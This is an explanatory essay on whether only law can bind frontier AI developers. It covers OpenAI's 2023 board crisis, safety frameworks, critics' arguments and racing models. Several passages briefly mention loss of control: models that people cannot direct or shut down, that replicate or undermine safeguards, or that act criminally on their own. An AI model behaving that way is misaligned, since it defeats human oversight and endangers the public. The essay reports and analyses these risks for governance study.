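# Whether Only External Regulation Can Bind Frontier AI Developers

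## The developers, their internal safeguards, and what makes a rule binding

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The list usually includes OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok), with a few Chinese companies such as DeepSeek close behind. The first five have published their own safety rules, and some have also adopted unusual ownership structures. Critics, including former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argue that no such arrangement can withstand commercial pressure and that only law can bind these companies. The dispute is between self-governance, meaning rules and bodies that a company sets up and can change itself, and external regulation, meaning duties that a public authority sets and that officials or courts enforce.

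Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, apply the word "frontier" to models capable enough to severely threaten public safety. They trace this usage to a July 2023 white paper they wrote with colleagues from universities, think tanks and industry. They expected the computing power for one such model to soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which only a handful of companies can afford. Lawmakers have therefore used computing power to decide which developers a rule covers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and the European Union's AI Act set it at 10^25. Anderljung and Korinek concede that computing power is a proxy for what a model can do, and that capability is itself only a proxy for danger. California added a revenue test. Legislators raised its threshold for a "large" developer from $100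 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier AI bill.

### The harms at issue

Three kinds of harm dominate the debate: weapons uplift, cyberattack and loss of control. Weapons uplift is help from a model that enables people to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon they could not otherwise have built. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety document, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, towards creating a known threat. Cyberattack covers models that find and exploit software flaws with little human work. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company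 wrote to meet new legal duties, includes under this heading any autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher than California's threshold for catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary of SB 53, gives the statutory test as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident to which the model materially contributed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 200 people would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

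### Safeguards inside the company

Internal safeguards range from a company's ownership to its test procedures. Under nonprofit control, a charity with a public mission appoints the business's directors. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and that body, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the for-profit company's board. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. A trust that can appoint directors gives people without a financial stake some of the power shareholders usually hold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can elect a majority of the company's board.

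A board safety committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is a group of directors who oversee management's safety decisions. The internal measure closest to daily work is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. OpenAI issued the first version of its framework in December 2023. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), that version sorted models into four risk levels, allowed deployment only of models rated "medium" or below after safeguards were applied, and gave the board a veto.

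### Rules from outside

The lightest external rule is a duty to disclose, such as the one in SB 53. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists what the law requires of covered developers: a published safety framework, a public report before each new frontier model, assessments of catastrophic risk for the state's emergency office, and reports of critical safety incidents. An audit goes further because an outsider checks whether the company's statements are true. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

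A public regulator that can license or block a system decides whether it is released. Anderljung and Korinek compare this to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aircraft before it flies. For the riskiest models, they suggest a "safety case", in which the developer has to persuade a regulator that the system is acceptable, so the regulator does not have to prove it dangerous. Public bodies can also act after release. Rost (2026) compares six governance arrangements in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and points to the US Food and Drug Administration, which can recall a medical device or withdraw its authorization.

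Courts impose liability after harm has occurred. The prospect of liability restrains a company beforehand only to the extent that its managers expect to be sued, lose and pay. Anderljung and Korinek thought that holding developers liable for reckless deployment would probably require new legislation.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Four of the six directors made the decision: Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire both men, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned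 as chief executive five days after his dismissal, according to MediaNama. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers.

### Four conditions for a binding rule

A rule binds a company, in the sense that matters here, if it holds when the company would rather not follow it. That takes four things:

1. The rule covers the conduct in question.
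2. Someone outside the company can detect a breach.
3. A breach costs the company more than it gains.
4. The company cannot rewrite or waive the rule.

The second and third conditions together affect whether a rule deters a breach. Suppose a breach earns the company G, outsiders catch it with probability p, and the company loses L if caught. Breaking the rule is then profitable, on average, whenever p × L is less than G. In an invented example, if an early release earns $200 million and outsiders catch one breach in four, the loss has to exceed $800 million before the rule deters. L can include lost customers, departing staff or an order to withdraw the product, as well as fines.

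A speed limit usually meets all four conditions. It applies to every driver on the road, a camera or a patrol can record the speed, the fine and eventually the loss of the licence outweigh the minutes saved, and drivers cannot raise the limit themselves. A New Year's resolution to run three times a week covers the conduct just as clearly, but nobody else checks whether the runner keeps it, missing a run brings only some embarrassment, and the runner can lower the target at any time.

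Both examples have exceptions. On an empty road without cameras, the second condition fails, and the limit depends on the driver's conscience. A runner can make a resolution nearly binding without any government by handing a friend $1,000 to give away after the first missed week and sending the friend the log from a running watch. The conditions require an outsider who has information and controls a penalty. The state is the most familiar such outsider, but others are conceivable. Anyone who claims that *only* law can bind a frontier developer must therefore also show that no private outsider can do for the company what the friend does for the runner.

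The fourth condition requires that the company be unable to rewrite the rule. If self-governance means rules that a company can change, it fails this condition by definition, and the thesis seems true only because of how its terms are defined. The thesis becomes a substantive claim once we distinguish between the company's governing bodies. A chief executive may be unable to change a rule that the board can change, and the board may answer to trustees it did not choose. Whether a rule that management cannot change counts as one the company cannot rewrite depends on how independent the board and trustees are in practice, which is a question of fact.

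### A safety framework under the four conditions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good test because it is long, public and fairly specific. Its coverage is reasonably good. OpenAI applies it to every frontier model it plans to release, to internal agents (models that carry out many-step tasks on their own) when they substantially advance the frontier, and to the development of models at the "Critical" level. The framework clearly covers biological and chemical weapons and cyberattack, but it only partly covers loss of control. OpenAI tracks a model's capacity to speed up AI research, but places the capacities to act alone for long periods, to replicate and to undermine safeguards in a weaker class for further study.

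Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, find a far larger gap. By their count, OpenAI does not prioritize 21 of the 24 risk categories in an MIT catalogue for evaluation. That number overstates the problem for the present question, because the catalogue includes discrimination, job quality and environmental harm, which OpenAI never meant this policy to govern.

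Detection is much weaker. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for major deployments, but it may redact or summarize them. It will bring in outside evaluators if it deems that a deployment warrants them and they are "available and feasible", and its internal Safety Advisory Group "may opt" for independent expert opinion. Outsiders could notice that a model had appeared without a safety report, but they can judge whether the safeguards behind a published report were good enough only from what OpenAI chooses to show them.

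The text sets no external penalty for a breach. Employees can report a suspected breach through an internal channel, and the company will take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it finds the report justified. Bad press and resignations may well hurt the company, but nobody has set their severity in advance, and they depend on the breach becoming known.

The fourth condition fails most plainly. OpenAI calls the framework a "living document". The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but under the ordinary decision process the chief executive or a delegate has the final say. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision, which is a real check, but the board is part of OpenAI. Coggins and colleagues graded the clauses by how strongly they constrain, on a scale from "allow" through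 "encourage" and "request" to "demand", and found no demands. This result follows partly from their method, because they treat the framework as "nothing more than a PDF file", and on that view no company policy could demand anything. Their more damaging finding comes from their reading of the clauses on the chief executive's powers, which does not depend on that view.

OpenAI has used its power to revise its own rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version dropped the earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk, and that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The clause is narrower than that description. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards after confirming that a rival has released such a system without comparable ones, provided that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, that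 OpenAI announces it, and that OpenAI remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether it meets these conditions, although it promises to share information supporting its judgment on the last one.

OpenAI was revising its framework for a second time in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it confirmed this in *Path to Astra* in September 2026. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had therefore written the condition for resuming its own work. The timing of the revision alone does not show bad faith, because OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework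 before any model reached that level. Revision is not a fault in itself, either. Anthropic has also rewritten its framework, and Anderljung and Korinek expect that even standards backed by a regulator would have to change substantially as knowledge grows. However, a developer that wanted a looser standard would then have to persuade the regulator.

### Binding and influencing

A rule that fails these conditions can still influence a company, meaning that the company acts differently because the rule exists. The runner's resolution may well get them out of the door through January. OpenAI applied the Critical label to its own model and attached stronger safeguards to it, though the framework gave no outsider the power to make it do so. Rost, who is harsh on voluntary commitments, grants that the leading developers have invested more in safety infrastructure than any law required, and that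 several have delayed or restricted releases after internal tests. But he rates these commitments as "failing" on accountability, which he defines, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, as outsiders being able to observe the conduct, make the company justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences. He acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings. His two observations are compatible, because the investments and delays concern influence, while accountability in his sense is close to what "binding" means here.

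Evidence that internal rules change conduct therefore does not refute the claim that only law can bind developers, but it does bear on whether binding them is necessary. Someone who thinks that influence removes most of the danger may accept the claim and still see little urgency in new law. The distinction between influencing and binding also applies to public bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, is external to the developers but can only influence them. Rost notes that it can neither compel a developer to hand over a model nor stop a release that it considers unsafe.

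It is hard to tell from a company's record whether its rules bind it, because a company that kept a promise may have given up little to do so. Cases where a rule conflicted with something the company badly wanted are more informative, but outsiders seldom learn how much the company wanted it.

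## Who made the argument, and the premises it rests on

In May 2024, six months after leaving OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued against self-governance in *The Economist*. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, both cautiously hopeful that OpenAI's structure could be a model for other developers, but their experience changed their minds. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024), they wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to begin building regulation at once.

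They treated OpenAI as the most favourable case for the view they opposed. They argued that if any company could have governed itself safely, it was OpenAI, because its nonprofit board had a mandate to uphold the company's mission.

The former OpenAI board members were wary of some kinds of regulation. According to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern itself* (2024), they urged policymakers to act independently of the leading companies and to watch for loopholes, regulatory capture (industry steering the rules towards its own interests) and "moats" (rules that shield established companies from newcomers). OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies* reports that Toner also proposed incident reporting and outside auditors in a TED talk, so that companies would not be left to assess themselves.

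Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, replied in *The Economist* on 30 May. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of witnesses and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they said the review had found that concerns about the pace of AI development had not led to Altman's dismissal. They also called him "highly forthcoming", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

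Taylor and Summers had chaired the committee that oversaw the review, so they were partly defending their own work. Their reply still has some force, because if safety did not prompt the dismissal, the episode is not a clear example of profit overriding safety. But the board used a power it legally held, and the staff and Microsoft made it back down. A board that cannot remove a chief executive over his candour would probably struggle to delay a lucrative product. The new directors' assurances also depended on the people who gave them, and Summers resigned in November 2025, as Metz reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (2025).

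### Scholars and employees

The view predates the article. In their July 2023 white paper, Anderljung, Korinek and their co-authors called industry self-regulation an important first step, but expected that governments would have to set standards and make companies comply. The board crisis strengthened this view. Within two weeks of Altman's dismissal, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, called the hope of meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms "a chimera". They compared AI with cybersecurity, where the US government relied for decades on voluntary frameworks that are widely considered to have failed.

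In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), the corporate governance scholar Roberto Tallarita used the OpenAI crisis to explain why a better-drafted charter might not help. Gatti's Jotwell review, *What Corporate Governance for AI?* (2024), sets out his lessons. A company can bind itself tightly, but its people can leave for one that has not. Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI by hiring Altman and his colleagues, without paying OpenAI's shareholders. Investors also want profits, so a company that truly ruled out making any would raise less money than one that stayed vague.

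Tallarita's last point concerns control in an emergency. No contract foresees everything, so corporate law gives someone the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. That right is of little use if the AI is uncontrollable and nobody can switch it off. He wanted legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes the passage in which he says corporate governance could help in a "transitional phase" but could not be a "long-term substitute" for public governance.

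Tallarita took the term "amoral drift", his name for a company's loss of social purpose, from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their model, a bidder offers a high price for a socially minded public company because it plans to run the company more profitably and less responsibly. Each shareholder weighs the price against the social damage, but counts the damage only in proportion to the chance that their own vote will decide the outcome. With thousands of shareholders, that chance is small, so even those who dislike the plan sell. Directors who want to stay in control anticipate this and abandon the social goals themselves.

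OpenAI had no dispersed shareholders of this kind, so the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold a stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. OpenAI's employees held equity, and a share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to its servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders but gave a stake in profits to people with far more leverage. *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that its explanation of what happened in November 2023 is speculative.

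The critics also included thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, who published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024 (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. Their main concern was that developers knew a great deal about their models' risks that outsiders did not, and had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. Confidentiality agreements kept staff quiet, and whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, so it does not help when the risky conduct is legal.

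The signatories asked the companies, rather than legislators, for four promises: to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. They distrusted self-governance, and proposed the promises as a stopgap while effective government oversight was missing. A later and much larger group of about 1,337 people, including senior staff at the major Western laboratories, asked the US government to help pace AI progress, according to Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI.

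### The argument step by step

None of these writers numbers the steps, but their reasoning fits the following pattern:

1. Commercial pressure to put speed and profit ahead of safety is strong, and it lasts as long as there are profits to win and rivals to fear.
2. The people under that pressure control the company's safeguards.
3. A law applies to all rivals at once, and no single company can rewrite it.
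4. Therefore, only law can bind a frontier developer.

The strength of the first premise depends on what "reliably" means in Toner and McCauley's sentence. Suppose a board has a 90 percent chance of resisting commercial pressure in each hard decision, independently of the others. The chance that it resists in ten decisions in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Those are bad odds if one lapse could cause a catastrophe, but the board looks fairly good if the company can repair its lapses. People who agree about how boards behave may therefore still disagree about self-governance, because they disagree about how severe and repairable a lapse would be.

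In the second premise, control has to include informal power. Neither OpenAI's employees nor Microsoft had the formal power to dismiss directors, but together they could threaten to leave the board in charge of a company without staff. If control meant only the legal right to change a rule, the premise would be false of OpenAI in 2023.

The third premise explains why a company might want a law that restrains it. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but it doesn't if they all have to slow down too. However, some rivals may be outside the law's reach, and several companies lobbying together may achieve what one cannot. Toner and McCauley's warning about capture implies that this premise can fail.

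The three premises do not rule out a private enforcer, such as an insurer or a donor with the right to sue. Tallarita considered this possibility in an essay on the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its social mission. The suit showed how weak such an outsider can be, because OpenAI had committed to work for the public benefit "when applicable", and the board decides when that is. Usually only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and Tallarita considers them too busy and understaffed to do so. A stricter contract could forbid particular deals, but it could not specify which chief executive to hire or when to dismiss one.

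He proposed giving outsiders both the power and a financial reason to enforce the mission, and he conceded that the problem might be insoluble. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no private outsider can do what the state does. Tallarita's observation that nobody has yet designed a watertight structure supports this premise but does not prove it.

### Four claims that people run together

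"Companies cannot govern themselves" can mean at least four things: (1) self-governance is insufficient and needs a supplement; (2) law is necessary, because no other supplement will do; (3) law is sufficient; or (4) internal structure is useless, so companies may as well stop experimenting with boards and trusts. The writers differ mainly on (2) and (4).

| | Self-governance is insufficient | Law is necessary | Law is sufficient | Internal structure is useless |
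|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and McCauley | Yes | Yes | Not claimed; they warn of loopholes and capture | Not claimed |
| Hilton and colleagues | Yes | Implied | Not claimed | No; they ask for better internal channels |
| Tallarita | Yes | Yes | Not claimed | No; it helps for a time |
| Harvard Law Review | Yes | Yes, if citizens judge the risks serious | Not claimed | No; it proposes new forms of pay and debt |
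| Lostri and colleagues | Yes | Only if society decides to regulate AI | Not claimed | Nearly |

Lostri and colleagues come closest to calling internal structure useless, since they see "no credible way for AI companies to commit to moving slowly". They take no position on whether regulating AI is wise, but they argue that if society wants to slow AI down, it will have to use the law.

The Harvard Law Review chapter, by contrast, explores internal remedies in detail. A company could give staff more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. It could also borrow through bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it keeps to its social goals, or through cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon those goals. It could then use the borrowed cash to pay staff and suppliers without giving them equity. But safety is hard to measure, and share awards usually pay out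 after about three years, while some harms may take decades to appear. Few investors want to buy such debt. The chapter concludes that citizens who think the risks are serious should not leave them to private arrangements.

Many writers want both external and internal governance. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) looks to the history of earlier technologies for lessons on both. Marcus reports in *Scoop* that William Saunders, who signed the employees' letter, said in an interview that internal governance was key.

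Others, such as the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, deny that law is necessary. Ferreras argues that regulating a technology "from the outside" while so many of its uses are unknown seems "unhelpful at best and counterproductive at worst". She would instead correct the imbalance of power inside companies. Her objection applies more to detailed technical rules, which quickly become outdated, than to a duty to report accidents, which a legislator can write without knowing what the next model will do.

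### From one failed board to every structure

Toner and McCauley argue that if the company with the best chance of governing itself failed, the others will fail too. This works only if OpenAI had the best chance. Lostri and colleagues recall that Toner had written a paper praising Anthropic's approach over OpenAI's. The paper's praise for Anthropic's approach doesn't amount to ranking its legal structure higher, but it makes OpenAI a less obvious best case. Legal structures do differ in strength, and a Lawfare article on hybrid companies rates both OpenAI's and Anthropic's as more promising than the ordinary benefit corporation, whose directors can use a public purpose as a pretext while pursuing profit.

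OpenAI's board also had faults that another company might avoid. Another Lawfare article, written when OpenAI was planning to become a public benefit corporation, recommends copying the protections of independent US agencies, for example by making safety directors hard to remove and changing their incentives. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* criticises the board's legitimacy, because four people made a momentous decision and explained it only vaguely. It proposes corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests. Neither proposal would obviously have stopped 700 employees from threatening to resign, although a board that explained itself and that the public recognised as its representative might have persuaded more of them to stay.

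Older companies provide some evidence against the inference that every such structure gives way. Foundations own or control a number of businesses, more often in Europe than in the United States, and the Harvard Law Review chapter reports that researchers have found these businesses fairly profitable. Some scholars think they are better able to resist short-term profit motives or keep to the foundation's mission. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors stay separate from management but still act like owners. However, these businesses generally did not need the vast sums of outside capital that frontier AI requires, or depend on a few hundred specialists whom a rival would quickly hire.

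The OpenAI case supports the narrower conclusion that formal control is fragile when the staff and the main supplier both stand to profit from the board's defeat and can leave together. It is reasonable to extend this conclusion to Anthropic, which fits much of that description. Its employees hold equity, Google and Amazon have invested heavily in it, and the trustees who appoint directors serve one-year terms. Extending the conclusion to every possible structure requires Tallarita's general argument about money and talent, because one failed board is not enough evidence.

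### What OpenAI and Anthropic's chief executive now accept

By 2026 the leaders of both companies were asking for binding law. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called for mandatory national requirements and objected that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules.

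Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had made a related but different argument in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that measures such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of labour-market data were "not enough", and asked for regulation that would let the government block a dangerous release. He was criticising public policies rather than companies' promises. He presumably does not think a developer's own judgement is sufficient either, but that is an inference from his proposal.

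OpenAI has therefore conceded that voluntary commitments are insufficient and that law is necessary, and Amodei's proposal commits him to much the same view. Lehane's reason is that capabilities have grown quickly. Amodei thinks the dangers are now definite enough to legislate against, whereas in 2023 and 2024 he feared that a law would miss the real risks. Neither endorses Toner and McCauley's diagnosis or rests his case on profit having overpowered his own company's safeguards. Lehane also denies that law is sufficient: "Laws alone will not make advanced AI safe."

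These statements are weaker evidence than a confession would be, because a law that binds rivals can benefit the company that asks for it. Lehane wants the rules to cover only the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, which would spare small startups but could still burden a challenger about to catch up. OpenAI had already asked for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems in *Governance of superintelligence*, published before the board crisis. By September 2026 it had begun backing specific bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse.

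OpenAI continues to rely on its own rules. Lehane promised that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework", but the company can still revise that framework on its own.

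## How competition and investors wear down internal safeguards

OpenAI can loosen its own safety framework, and the first premise of the case against self-governance is that rivals and funders give it a reason to. Competition alone can be enough of a reason, even when every manager involved would prefer to go slowly.

### A two-company game

Suppose two developers each have a powerful model nearly ready. Each must decide whether to release it or hold it back for more safety work. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to each company, with the first company's number listed first.

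| | Second company holds back | Second company proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| First company holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| First company proceeds | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

The first company does better by proceeding, whatever the second does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the second holds back, and 3 instead of 2 if the second proceeds. The same is true for the second company, so both proceed and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back.

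Now suppose the first company has a charter that lowers its payoff from proceeding by more than 2, say by 2.5. Proceeding is then worth 5.5 if the rival holds back and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the first company holds back in either case. But the second company has no such charter and still proceeds, so the first gets 2 and the second gets 8.

The first company's investors, customers and staff now have reasons to press for a looser charter. Investors would rather fund the rival, which is worth 8, customers want the newer model, and staff who hold shares can see what shares in the rival are worth. Repealing the charter would raise the company's own payoff only from 2 to 3. An engineer would gain much more by moving to the rival, so a threat to leave is believable. The directors may also sincerely believe that a shrinking company has little say in how safely anyone builds AI. Anthropic had pledged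 to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor. A penalty of more than 2 on both companies for failing to hold back would avoid the problem by making restraint the best choice for each.

In this game the rival ignores the first company's restraint, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models rivals that respond. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out all three. In the baseline, each spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one developer cuts its share almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs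 only to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. The same cut by all three would lower it to 6 percent. Restraint by one developer therefore achieves about 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

The model also shows how much of the pressure comes from rivalry. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. For three developers deciding jointly, the required cut in cumulative hazard equals the monthly discount rate r, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. For a developer that is racing, it is

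Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is Nr because each developer counts only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term is the gain from beating rivals. With Gan's numbers the sum is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent, 33 times the joint figure.

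The direction of this result deserves more trust than its size. Gan took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ so that racing developers would spend 50 percent on capability research, which makes the importance of the prize partly an assumption. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the racing developer's hurdle is 6.9 times the joint one. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, they race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent.

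### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had earlier modelled the choice of safety level itself. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards rivals. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

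When none of the n teams knows anyone's skill, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The danger therefore rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as μ increases.

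Knowledge makes matters worse in most cases. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to complete safety, so a close race is a dangerous one. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
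| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals doesn't always increase the danger. If teams know only their own skill, and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. At μ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

In this model, sincere concern about safety can make a race worse, even if no developer is greedy. A developer whose founders believe that its rivals are reckless has a high e, because it expects a rival's victory to be nearly as bad as a disaster.

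The finding on knowledge depends on teams choosing only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm gains by leaving. At moderate risk, the firms may either race or pace themselves. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not, even without government involvement. Openness helps sustain pacing, because a firm that can hide its progress until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

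The two-company game changes in a similar way if disaster can ruin both players. Suppose that whenever at least one company proceeds, there is a chance q that both end with nothing. Proceeding against a cautious rival is then worth 8(1 − q), which drops below the 6 from mutual restraint once q exceeds 25 percent. Proceeding against a rival that is also proceeding is worth 3(1 − q), still better than the 2(1 − q) from holding back. Above that threshold, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects from the other. This seriously limits the first premise, but only for disasters that would destroy the companies themselves, and a developer might well stay in business after an outsider used its model to poison a city.

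There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 330 people play a race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but added to the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The preregistered hypotheses were not supported. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The effect of falling behind, which the title emphasises, was less robust (p = 0.048 in one specification and 0.113 in another). Players risked only their own winnings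 and had no board or charter to restrain them, so the experiment tests how competition tempts people to take risks but not whether internal safeguards would restrain them.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, and the experts on average gave them a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody added new safeguards. These ratings are informed opinion and don't show that competition has worn down any particular company's rules.

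### Why markets underpay for safety

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, suggest in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers together hold companies in older industries accountable for their failures. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI, where buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and often the developer can't either. Many of the harms also fall on people who neither built nor bought the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about third parties, and adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed or hard to trace to their source.

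Askell and colleagues also work out when a company would invest in safety in the hope that its rival will do the same. If p is the probability that the rival cooperates, cooperating is worthwhile when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Here a is the payoff when both cooperate, b when the company cooperates alone, c when it exploits a cooperative rival, and d when neither cooperates. Cooperation therefore becomes easier with more trust (higher p), larger shared gains (higher a), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (higher b), less to gain from exploiting a rival (lower c), and a worse outcome when neither cooperates (lower d).

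With the payoffs of the two-company game, the left side is 2 + 4p and the right side is 3 + 5p, which is always larger. Trust alone cannot help, because even a company certain of its rival's restraint does best by proceeding alone. But if the payoff for proceeding alone fell from 8 to 5, the right side would be 3 + 2p, and cooperation would be worthwhile once p exceeded one half. Anything that shrinks the reward for being first, such as customers being able to switch models easily later, can therefore make trust useful.

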